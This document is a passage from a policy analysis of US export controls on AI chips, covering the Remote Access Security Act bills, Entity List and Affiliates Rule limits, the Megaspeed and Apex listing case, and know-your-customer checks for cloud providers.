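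Parts of this system already existed. According to Baker McKenzie, BIS warned in guidance that supplying chips to train AI models on behalf of companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries could trigger the EAR's catch-all controls on dangerous uses and users. BIS has also tied data-centre rules to named parties. A copy of the regulations kept by CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, includes conditions for "validated end users", operators that BIS approves in advance. These conditions set special requirements for people of any nationality who work for a party on the Entity List or the Treasury's blocking list. Some of those conditions came from the AI Diffusion Rule, most of which BIS removed in November 2026, so they may no longer be in force.

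BIS used an end-use control for the November 2026 rule and based it on where the customer is headquartered. Replacing that test with a list of names would be a small drafting change and would be easier for the data centre, which could look a customer up instead of tracing its ultimate parent.

As with letters to chip suppliers, the weakness is the chips that the data centre already has, because BIS cannot easily attach a new condition to a completed sale. BIS (2026) assured genuine operators in May 2026 that they did not have to shut down existing data centres while it clarified the rules on buyers with Chinese parents. Even the November rule relies on future supply. An existing data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold and doesn't get a licence in time will "face future export restrictions", as quoted by Morrison Foerster. That is a serious threat to a company that plans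 to expand, but much less so to one that has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.

Nor can BIS put an export condition on a chip that never leaves the United States.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The remaining option is for Congress to let BIS control remote access as well as exports. The House passed a bill to do this in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Latham & Watkins. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. The House passed it in January 2026 after Lawler moved to suspend the rules, a shortcut that requires a two-thirds majority (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

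Four senators introduced their own version in December 2025. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office, gives the example of a Chinese company that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. Under the bill, Commerce could require a licence for this if it determined the access was a risk to national security.

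The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* is much broader than the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | That of a "foreign person of concern", linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| Which items | Everything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items |
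| Which services | Any network connection, including the internet and cloud computing | Infrastructure as a service |
| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| What the Commerce Secretary must find | That use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | That use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| When the power ends | No end date | Ten years after enactment |

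#### Who counts as a foreign person of concern

The House text has no such category, so BIS could use it against a Chinese university, a Singaporean reseller or a Canadian bank, provided the Secretary made the finding about risk.

The Senate definition covers the four governments and entities located or headquartered in their countries, counting Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It also covers any entity whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries, and any "person subject to the jurisdiction" of one of those governments, a phrase that could be read to include a Chinese citizen living in Germany.

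The Senate text would easily cover iFlytek, SenseTime and Zhipu, but it would be harder to apply to a middleman. Suppose a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners rents chips in Malaysia and passes the computing on to a listed Chinese institute. BIS can put the Singaporean company on the Entity List, but under the Senate text it could not restrict that company's own remote access unless the company came under Chinese jurisdiction. BIS would instead have to show that the institute was using the chips. The House text would let BIS restrict the middleman's access directly.

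#### Which cloud services the bills include

A developer that rents bare servers is using infrastructure as a service. It can instead run the same calculations on the same chips through a managed platform, where the provider manages the machines and the training software and the customer supplies data and instructions. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, so a listed company that lost access to rented servers could move its training to a managed platform. IAPS therefore wants the Senate to add managed platforms.

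The House text also seems to cover finished software used online. BIS could then restrict access to American AI models, a power that was in doubt when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. This power has some appeal against a named user, since stopping a military institute from renting chips makes little sense if it can still pay for an American model that runs on them. IAPS warns that a broad definition could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software. It suggests that Congress specify what BIS may and may not do with online software, and does not see the risk as a reason to exclude it.

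#### Could BIS use the power against named parties only?

Either bill would allow a listing to cover rented computing. The export-control statute already requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten national security or foreign policy, and to restrict exports to them. Both bills add remote access to the paragraph on restricting exports to those listed. BIS could then amend the Entity List rule so that a licence requirement applies to rented computing as well as exports, either for every entry or only for those it marks.

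BIS would have to write the regulation before the Act could change any existing listing. Both bills require the Secretary to keep Congress informed of BIS's plans.

The finding about risk could cause more trouble for a named-user control than the definitions do. BIS can add a company to the Entity List because it poses a significant risk of acting against US interests in future. The House standard, "could pose", is close to that. The Senate standard, "has demonstrated", could be read strictly to require that somebody has already used the item dangerously. Under that reading, BIS might have enough evidence to list a company but too little to stop it renting computing.

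The Senate text also gives examples of dangerous use:

- training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, carries out automated cyberattacks, or evades human control by deception;
- using tools designed mainly for offensive cyber operations;
- carrying out surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights.

iFlytek's work in Xinjiang fits the surveillance example. Conventional military work, such as controlling drones or finding ships in satellite images, isn't among them, although that kind of work is a leading reason for naming Chinese users in the first place. The examples follow the words "such as", so BIS could go beyond them, but a company challenging the decision would certainly point to the omission.

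#### Where the legislation stands

The Senate has not passed the Act as a separate bill. In early December 2026, remote-access language moved into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator McCormick backed the language and that it is part of the AI Overwatch Act, which would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

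McCormick's original bill had been waiting for nearly a year in the Senate Banking Committee, which Tim Scott chairs. Scott first endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

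Chris McGuire said the bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This goes further than the House and Senate versions of the Remote Access Security Act, which let BIS impose controls but don't order it to. BIS could use a discretionary power to restrict a dozen named users and leave everyone else alone. If Congress orders a licence requirement for a whole class of customers, BIS could not comply by restricting only a short list of names.

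### Where a named user could still rent

The table below applies to a Chinese company that is on the Entity List but not under Treasury blocking sanctions. The three middle columns show what each measure could do if BIS wrote a rule for named users. The last column shows the situation in early December 2026. Indonesia stands for any country outside China and the United States.

| Data centre and provider | US-persons control | Restriction on the chip | Remote Access Security Act | Could the company rent lawfully now? |
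|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, American provider | Covers the provider | No: the chip is not exported | Covers users who log in from abroad | **Yes** |
| United States, Chinese or other foreign provider | Covers anyone operating in the United States | No: the chip is not exported | Covers users who log in from abroad | **Yes** |
| Indonesia, American provider | Covers the provider, but not a separate foreign subsidiary | Covers new chips | Yes | **Yes, within limits** |
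| Indonesia, French or Indonesian provider | Covers only Americans who take part | Covers new chips | Yes, if BIS can enforce it there | **Yes, within limits** |
| Indonesia, Chinese provider | Covers only Americans who take part | Covers new chips, which already need a licence | Yes, if BIS can enforce it there | **Yes, within limits, on chips obtained lawfully** |
| China, Chinese provider | Covers only Americans who take part | Covers only chips sold under a US licence | On paper | **Yes, on chips obtained lawfully** |

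Every "yes" assumes that no US person knowingly supports military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. "Within limits" refers to the November 2026 rule, which restricts chip supplies to a data centre once its Chinese customers together use more than a set amount of computing. Below that amount, a listed company is in the same position as any other Chinese customer.

The two American rows are the strangest, because a company that the US government has named as a threat may rent chips in Virginia with fewer restrictions than in Jakarta. BIS could deal with military, police and intelligence users in the United States by finishing the rules it proposed in 2024. It would probably need the new statute to deal with a commercial developer such as Zhipu.

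Even the statute would not apply if a listed Chinese company set up a subsidiary in California and the subsidiary's engineers rented chips in Texas. The subsidiary would be an American company, so it would not be a "foreign person" under the House text. It would be a "foreign person of concern" under the Senate text, because its ultimate parent is Chinese, but that text covers only access from outside the United States. BIS couldn't put the subsidiary on the Entity List either, since the list excludes US persons.

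The parent's listing might still matter when the subsidiary sends the finished model to Beijing. The subsidiary is in the United States and can be an exporter, unlike the foreign customer in BIS's 2009 letter. If the parent's entry applies to everything under the EAR, and the model's weights count as software or technology, sending them to Beijing arguably needs a licence. This licence requirement would no longer depend on the special classification for AI model weights, which BIS abolished in November 2026. Publishing the weights would probably avoid the requirement, because the EAR generally exclude published information.

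The Act would apply inside China, but BIS could do little to enforce it there. A US-made chip in Shanghai remains under US jurisdiction, so logging in to it from Hefei would count as remote access under both bills. BIS could require iFlytek to have a licence for this. But it cannot inspect the data centre without the Chinese government's consent, and a provider like AI-Galaxy, which already has its chips, has little reason to turn a customer away because the US government tells it to.

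## Subsidiaries, front companies and middlemen

Each Entity List entry covers a specific legal entity, and setting up a new one costs little. Even if Congress lets BIS apply listings to rented computing, a listed company could still get access through a subsidiary, a new company run by its former managers, or an independent reseller. A supplier that checks who owns its customer might find the link to a subsidiary, but probably not the link to the new company or the reseller.

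### How a list falls behind

For most of the list's history, and again since November 2025, BIS has applied an entry only to the listed company and any part of it that is not "legally distinct". This includes a branch in the same country, even one that trades under another name, but BIS has to list a subsidiary separately if it is a separate company. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) gives the example of a listed Chinese company with a sales office in Malaysia. The entry did not apply to the office unless BIS had listed the office too, or there was information that the goods were really for the Chinese company.

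BIS can take years to list a company's subsidiaries. It listed the server maker Inspur Group in March 2023, but didn't add six of its subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan, until March 2025. These subsidiaries were not hidden, and one of them, Inspur Electronic Information, trades on the Shenzhen stock exchange and publishes accounts.

Nettrix was harder to connect to a listed company. BIS listed Sugon, a supercomputer maker, in June 2019. Former Sugon executives founded Nettrix, a server maker, about six months later, according to a 2024 New York Times report. BIS listed Nettrix in March 2025, together with Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin. It based these listings on what the companies did rather than who owned them. They had supplied Sugon with Intel and Nvidia hardware, Microsoft software and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade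 blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*.

The delay can be even longer. In October 2024 BIS listed nine Pakistani companies as fronts and purchasing agents for a company it had listed in 2014, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 26 Companies to the Entity List* (2024). Some of the nine may have been new, so BIS may not have overlooked all of them for ten years. But nobody can measure the delay for fronts that BIS has never noticed.

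Registering a company can take only a few days, but BIS needs specific facts, a committee vote and a published rule to list it. BIS complained in 2025 that naming affiliates one at a time took substantial effort and that listed companies could respond by creating more.

### The Affiliates Rule

BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and extended listings automatically. BIS borrowed the ownership test that the Treasury uses for blocking sanctions. If listed parties together own 50% or more of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, the restrictions on the owners apply to that company too. The rule covered the Entity List, the Military End-User List and parties under certain Treasury sanctions.

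Suppose two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 25% of an unlisted data-centre company in Malaysia. Together they own 55%, so the rule applies, even though neither controls the company alone and the two may never have coordinated. If their entries set different licence terms, the stricter terms apply to the Malaysian company. For example, if the 25% owner needs a licence for everything under the EAR, with a presumption of denial, and the 30% owner faces milder terms, the Malaysian company gets the 25% owner's terms.

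If the only listed owner holds one third of the company, the rule does not apply because the stake is below 50%. BIS treats a significant minority stake as a red flag, so a seller should look more closely at who controls the company and where the goods might go. The committee can also list the company by name if it has enough evidence.

Inspur reportedly owns one third of the parent of Aivres, the Silicon Valley company that sold the servers in the INF Tech case. The Affiliates Rule would not have applied to Aivres even if Inspur had owned all of it, because the rule covers only foreign companies.

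| Listed parties' stake in an unlisted foreign company | Total | Does the listing extend to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed owners with 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes, on the stricter owner's terms |
| The same two, after the larger owner sells 6 points to an unlisted buyer | 49% | No, but it is a red flag |
| One listed owner with one third | 33.3% | No, but it is a red flag |
| A listed owner whose share the seller cannot establish | Unknown | The seller needs a licence unless it can resolve the doubt or an exception applies |

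In a chain of companies, the rule tests each link separately instead of multiplying the percentages. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a data centre. The listed company's economic interest in the data centre is only 25%, but the restrictions apply to both the holding company and the data centre, because the holding company counts as fully restricted once it meets the test. If the listed company instead owned 49% of a holding company that owned the whole data centre, its economic interest would be 49%, yet neither the holding company nor the data centre would meet the test.

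A listed group can therefore arrange its shareholdings to stay below the threshold. The buyer of the 6 percentage points in the table could be a group of the seller's own executives, much as in iFlytek's reported sale of iFlytek Digital. BIS asked the public whether the threshold should be lower. A threshold of 25% would force listed groups to sell larger stakes to avoid it, but it would also restrict companies in which a listed party is merely an investor.

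The rule also would not have applied to Nettrix unless Sugon owned at least half of it, and it does not apply to a reseller with no listed shareholders.

#### How many companies would it add?

BIS expected the rule to lead to 245 more licence applications a year and 35 more appeals, but did not estimate how many companies it would affect. The Entity List covered more than 3,400 parties in September 2025, according to Kharon, which sells sanctions data. If those parties had an average of two unlisted, majority-owned foreign subsidiaries each (a number invented for illustration), the rule would have added more than 6,800 companies.

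The 245 applications are consistent with a number like that, because a supplier that stops selling to an affiliate never applies for a licence, and many affiliates buy nothing that is subject to the EAR.

BIS acknowledged that, under the Affiliates Rule, its public screening list would no longer show every company subject to Entity List requirements. Sellers would have had to trace ownership themselves, and they would have been liable for a mistake even if they did not know that a listed party owned the customer. The rule would thus have removed part of a list's appeal, which is that the government identifies the restricted companies and sellers only check names.

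The rule had a more basic limit for cloud computing, because it applied existing listings to more companies without covering more activities. A subsidiary that came under the rule could still rent an Nvidia chip in Johor, just as its listed parent could. If BIS extends listings to remote access, an ownership rule will matter a great deal, since opening an account in a subsidiary's name is the most obvious way to avoid a listing.

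### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule was in effect for 42 days. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 as part of the truce in which China paused its new rare earth controls, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. The Federal Register (2025) text stayed the changes until 9 November 2026 without repealing them.

Shortly before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) gives no policy reason. BIS said that it had not yet considered the public's comments on the original rule and would do so in later rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return when the suspension ends.

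By then, Chinese groups will have had 14 months to prepare for a test whose threshold they already know. Squire Patton Boggs advised its clients to study their business partners' ownership during the pause, but a listed company can change its ownership in that time.

### A headquarters test for subsidiaries

For advanced chips, a different rule already covers most Chinese subsidiaries abroad. It requires a licence when the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and BIS reaffirmed it on 31 May 2026. The same requirement applies to companies from Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries.

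The license requirement based on headquarters dates from November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce that system, so sellers had reason to wonder whether the headquarters requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that BIS had stopped enforcing the new requirements based on destination but still enforced the older one based on headquarters.

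The timing added to the confusion. Earlier that month the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded that BIS's promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, think this conclusion has little practical effect, because the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. They also note that BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips without defining the term.

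| | Affiliates Rule | Requirement confirmed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies abroad | Those that listed parties own by half or more | Those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China |
| Must an owner be on a list? | Yes | No |
| Which items | Whatever the owner's entry specifies, often everything under the EAR | Advanced chips and equipment containing them |
| Position in early December 2026 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | In force |
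| A simple way round it | Sell shares until listed parties hold less than half | Let a company with a non-Chinese parent buy the chips |

A Singapore subsidiary of Inspur therefore needs a licence for Blackwell chips whether or not BIS has named it. If Inspur is plainly the parent, the seller does not have to work out whether Inspur's stake is 49% or 51%. As a result, the suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for sales of AI chips than for sales of ordinary processors, networking equipment and software.

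The headquarters test ignores what a company does, so it also covers the overseas branches of Chinese banks and car makers. It does not cover a buyer whose parent company really is Singaporean, so a Chinese customer that cannot buy chips in its own name has an obvious reason to look for such a buyer to act as a middleman.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest known example of such a middleman. It won Nvidia's approval in 2023, when it was four days old, and later became Nvidia's biggest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

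Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that they contained about $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes that total as covering contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not show how many chips were delivered. The records also included about $300 million in cloud-services agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries.

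#### The Chinese customer

The best-documented Chinese customer is Alibaba, which dealt with Megaspeed through Apex Enterprise Solutions, a company it set up in Singapore in July 2023. Apex's immediate owner is Cloud Intelligence, a Cayman Islands company, and its ultimate owner is Alibaba Group, according to Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

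In June 2024 Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex as security for its contractual obligations. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* that Megaspeed's internal records reportedly list $3.6 billion in refundable deposits from Apex. The agreements covered Blackwell-based systems and computing capacity through 2028. Megaspeed also ordered $804 million of servers built on Nvidia's GB300 chips from a company linked to Inspur.

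These arrangements could have an innocent explanation, since a cloud customer that wants a lot of capacity may pay in advance so that the provider can afford the hardware, and take a claim on the hardware in case the provider fails to deliver. If the chips stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba only used them remotely, the rental itself would have been lawful in most cases under the view of cloud services that BIS has held since 2009. But Apex, whose parent is headquartered in China, would have needed a licence to buy the same chips. The deposits suggest that Alibaba's money helped to pay for hardware that Alibaba could not freely buy, which is why a headquarters test applied only to the buyer did so little.

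The more serious suspicion is that somebody sent chips to China itself, which would have required a licence. Bloomberg reported in late November 2026 that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder and former chief executive. The report is evidence that restricted chips reached China, but Huang's link to the data centre does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspicion against Megaspeed as being that it sold Chinese companies remote access. Press accounts sometimes conflate the two suspicions, though only shipping the chips would clearly have broken US law at the time.

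#### The investigation

Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed to check how it was using its equipment, and interviewed Huang. The Department of Justice (2026) gave this timeline in a joint statement with Commerce on 17 November 2026 and said that it now leads a criminal investigation.

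The statement was unusual because the departments rarely comment on open cases, and it was partly a rebuttal of press reports. The New York Times had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed it to Justice after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators and claimed to have a senior Commerce official's approval. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Commerce officials denied that the official had told investigators to share information or had interfered. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Commerce was slow to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

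The timeline shows that the government did not drop the case, but the criticism that it delayed still stands. A listing requires far less evidence than a prosecution. Investigators sometimes keep an inquiry quiet to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about this one since the site visit in June 2025.

Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. It says Huang left in August 2025. Singapore is running a separate inquiry into whether the company broke local law. According to ChinaTechNews, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said an earlier investigation of Huang had found no basis for further prosecution because the chips had only passed through Singapore. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that both governments' inquiries were continuing when the company was listed.

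#### The listing

BIS filed the listing on 23 November 2026, for publication in the Federal Register two days later. It named seven companies:

| Company | Country in the listing | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | The cloud company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Subsidiary that pledged equipment to Apex |
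| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Subsidiary |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Subsidiary of Alibaba |

Suppliers now need a licence to send any of the seven companies any item subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the Federal Register rule's reason for the listing, a "significant risk" that the companies are, or will become, involved in diverting advanced chips and similar goods to unauthorised uses or users.

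BIS did not find that any diversion had happened, and it did not name Alibaba as Apex's parent. The legal test requires only a significant risk, and BIS had used similar reasoning before. In January 2025 it listed PowerAir of Singapore and a group of companies around the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, partly because they posed a risk of diverting goods to Huawei, according to the official text on govinfo, the US government's document archive. But in that case BIS also accused the companies of contributing to China's development of advanced chips.

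Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" because Apex "has never diverted" restricted chips. The listing could be lawful even if that is true. To defend it, BIS would need specific facts about the risk Apex posed, and it has published none. Those facts may include the deposits and the pledged equipment, but these would support a case about financing better than one about smuggling.

One of the names may also be wrong, or listed under the wrong country. Malaysia recognises only two of the three companies listed under it, according to 報新聞's *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026). The one it doesn't recognise is probably PT Megaspeed International, since the names of Indonesian limited companies begin with "PT". While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an entry normally applies to a company's addresses in the country under which BIS lists it, so an Indonesian address might fall outside an entry for Malaysia.

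### What naming the middleman gains

The main advantage of listing a reseller is that BIS does not have to identify the users behind it. In an invented example, a reseller rents 10,000 chips to 25 Chinese customers, and BIS has good evidence against three of them, which together use 2,000 chips. Even if listings covered rented computing, naming those three would affect only 20% of the chips. Naming the reseller would make it harder to supply it with new chips, which would affect all 25 customers, including any military users BIS has missed.

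BIS can also collect evidence for naming a reseller more easily than evidence for naming a final user on military grounds. It can compare Nvidia's sales records with what inspectors find in the data centre, as it was in a position to do with Megaspeed. For a final user, it has to learn what a laboratory in Hefei, for example, does with its computing.

Listing a reseller has legal force that listing a renter lacks, because the reseller receives goods. The Megaspeed entries cover spare parts and much of the software for the servers as well as new chips, so they could gradually make the existing machines harder to maintain, but they do not require Megaspeed to switch anything off.

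This approach is less precise. If the three customers in the example are the only ones doing military work, only 12% of the Chinese customers affected are the government's intended targets. Any Singaporean or Malaysian customers of the same reseller would also be affected.

Listing the middleman also leaves its customers free to go elsewhere. BIS named one Alibaba subsidiary, but not Alibaba or the rest of its group. Even with the Affiliates Rule in force, a listing would cover companies that Apex owns, but not its parent or sister companies. Apex can still rent chips, and suppliers already needed a licence to sell it advanced chips before the listing. The listing extended the licence requirement to other goods under the EAR, added a presumption of denial, and publicly warned suppliers about Apex.

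### How easily a middleman can be replaced

Megaspeed would be very easy to replace as a legal entity, and the group may already have companies that could take over. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). BIS listed four subsidiaries, under two countries, so at least three remain unlisted unless the group has since closed or sold the others. If the Affiliates Rule were in force, it would automatically cover any that Megaspeed owned half or more of. There is no public evidence that any of the unlisted subsidiaries deals in restricted chips.

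A company seeking to replace Megaspeed's business would need data-centre space, power, billions of dollars and a supplier willing to sell to it. Money may be the easiest of these to get, because a customer that paid one provider $3.6 billion in deposits could presumably finance another. Chips would be harder to get. Nvidia approved Megaspeed within days in 2023, but it would probably not do the same for a similar company now. Nvidia's "no sell" decision probably did more than the Entity List to stop Megaspeed's growth, since it came 17 months earlier and cut off the company's most important source of chips.

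Criminal charges can reach people whom a listing misses, because someone who runs a front company can close it and register another but cannot escape an indictment that way. The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 people in six investigations into semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. It had announced no charges in the Megaspeed case by the time of the listing. Charges would also depend on proving a crime, so they would not help against a provider that had bought its chips and rented them out lawfully.

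The November 2026 remote-access rule makes it harder to replace a named company with a new one, because the rule doesn't depend on names. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added the licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. A successor to Megaspeed in Kuala Lumpur would therefore have to come to BIS's attention before it received its first rack, instead of a year or two afterwards. A successor in Japan would not face that requirement, but its supplier would need a licence if the data centre served Chinese companies on a significant scale.

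Under this system, the Bureau of Industry and Security can still punish middlemen by listing them. In the November rule, it threatened to list foreign companies involved in evasion and to consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. Listing is a more useful punishment now than it was against Megaspeed, because a replacement company in one of the five countries can no longer simply place an order.

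## How a cloud provider can tell who its customer is

If BIS lists a research institute in Hefei and forbids cloud providers to rent it advanced chips, the institute is unlikely to order them in its own name. The order may come from a new company in Singapore or a reseller in Hong Kong, so the provider has to find out who will use the chips. The usual procedure is a know-your-customer check, which banks developed and now use against money laundering.

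### The steps of a check

Egan and Heim adapted the banks' procedure into a checklist for cloud providers. Take an invented customer, Lion Bay Computing of Singapore, which wants to rent 2,000 chips in Malaysia. The check would go roughly like this:

1. **Identity.** Lion Bay hands over its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and the provider compares them with Singapore's company register. This proves only that the company exists. A front company's papers are usually genuine too.
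2. **Ownership.** The provider asks who owns Lion Bay, and who owns those owners, until it reaches actual people. It records each person's name, aliases, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number.
3. **Screening.** The provider compares every company and person it has found with the Entity List and the Treasury's blocking list.
4. **Payment and location.** It looks at where Lion Bay's money comes from, which internet addresses its staff log in from, and where large amounts of data go. If Lion Bay claims to serve Singaporean hospitals but sends all its data to Hefei, the provider should ask why.
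5. **Purpose.** Lion Bay describes in general terms what it wants the chips for and names anyone it will sublet them to.
6. **Review.** The provider repeats the check if Lion Bay orders much more computing or starts using it in a way that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

In the second step, the provider looks for the customer's "beneficial owners", which US rules generally define as individuals who exercise substantial control over a company or own at least 25% of it. The 25% threshold is for working out whom the provider has to identify, and is separate from the 50% test in the suspended Affiliates Rule, which is for working out which companies a listing covers. The Entity List mostly contains organisations, and a state institute may have no individual owner, so a provider that records only the individuals at the top of the ownership chain could miss a listed company in the middle.

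Checking a customer's name against the list of restricted users can be difficult because different Chinese names can have the same spelling in Latin letters, and a company may translate its own name differently on different documents. A registration number resolves most of these cases, if the provider has asked for it and the list includes it.

### What providers collected before 2026

Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced computing. Data centres abroad had even less reason to check, because export controls generally did not yet restrict remote access, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

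The Treasury's sanctions gave American providers a reason to check names, because a provider can be fined for serving a blocked party even unknowingly. But the sanctions did not specify which documents to collect. When the Commerce Department asked about this in 2021, companies replied that the industry had no standard set of customer data. Providers normally required an email address and a means of payment.

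Cloud providers know more about their biggest customers. A customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and the provider will want to be sure of getting paid. Egan and Heim thought that some providers might therefore already run something like a know-your-customer check. But a credit check only establishes that the customer has money, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex, which reportedly paid Megaspeed $3.6 billion in deposits, would have passed one easily.

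### The January 2024 proposal

Commerce proposed a general duty to identify customers in January 2024, mainly to make foreign hackers who rent American servers easier to trace. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made every American provider of infrastructure as a service run a written identification programme. At a minimum, the provider would have had to:

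- collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and internet addresses;
- verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were;
- decide in advance when to refuse, monitor or close an account it could not verify;
- keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account;
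- certify to Commerce every year that the programme was up to date, and report how often verification had failed.

Providers could choose their own verification methods. The Commerce Department left out national identification numbers because companies had said that verifying them would be too burdensome. Omitting the numbers would have made the programme cheaper, but providers would have had to screen people with common names by name and address.

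Under the proposal, an American provider could also have done business only with foreign resellers that had their own programmes for identifying customers. It would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that turned out not to be running its programme. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report the customer and the training run to Commerce.

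The proposal would have changed little for Chinese companies renting computing power in South-East Asia. It applied to American providers and their resellers, so it did not cover an Indonesian company renting out its own servers. Commerce also agreed with companies that the duty should not extend to American providers' foreign subsidiaries, so a provider could have avoided it by signing up Asian customers through a subsidiary in Singapore.

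Commerce appears to have neither completed nor withdrawn the proposal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the legal basis for the proposal's reseller checks and training reports. The basic identity checks and the special measures against named accounts are still based on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in 2021.

### Checking only the largest users

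Egan and Heim wanted a much more thorough check on far fewer customers. It would apply once a customer's total computing passed a set number of arithmetic operations. The provider can work out that total from its billing records.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so 4,000 of them can perform about 3.5 × 10²³ in a day. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer with 4,000 chips would trigger the first on day 15 and the second on day 24, and would reach the threshold on day 29. If it had not passed the check by then, the provider would cut off its access.

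This method overstates how much computing the customer has done, since chips rarely run at full speed. Developers also refine a model over several attempts, so their total computing could be two to four times what the final training run uses. A customer might therefore cross the threshold without training any single model of that size. This error is harmless in an identity check, because the customer only has to fill in some forms earlier than necessary.

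The two researchers expected few customers to be near the threshold. Most use far too little computing to reach it, and a developer of leading models will usually pass it by a wide margin. They also proposed combining their scheme with the identity checks in the 2021 order, so that every customer would face a light check and only the largest would face the full one.

### What a size threshold gains

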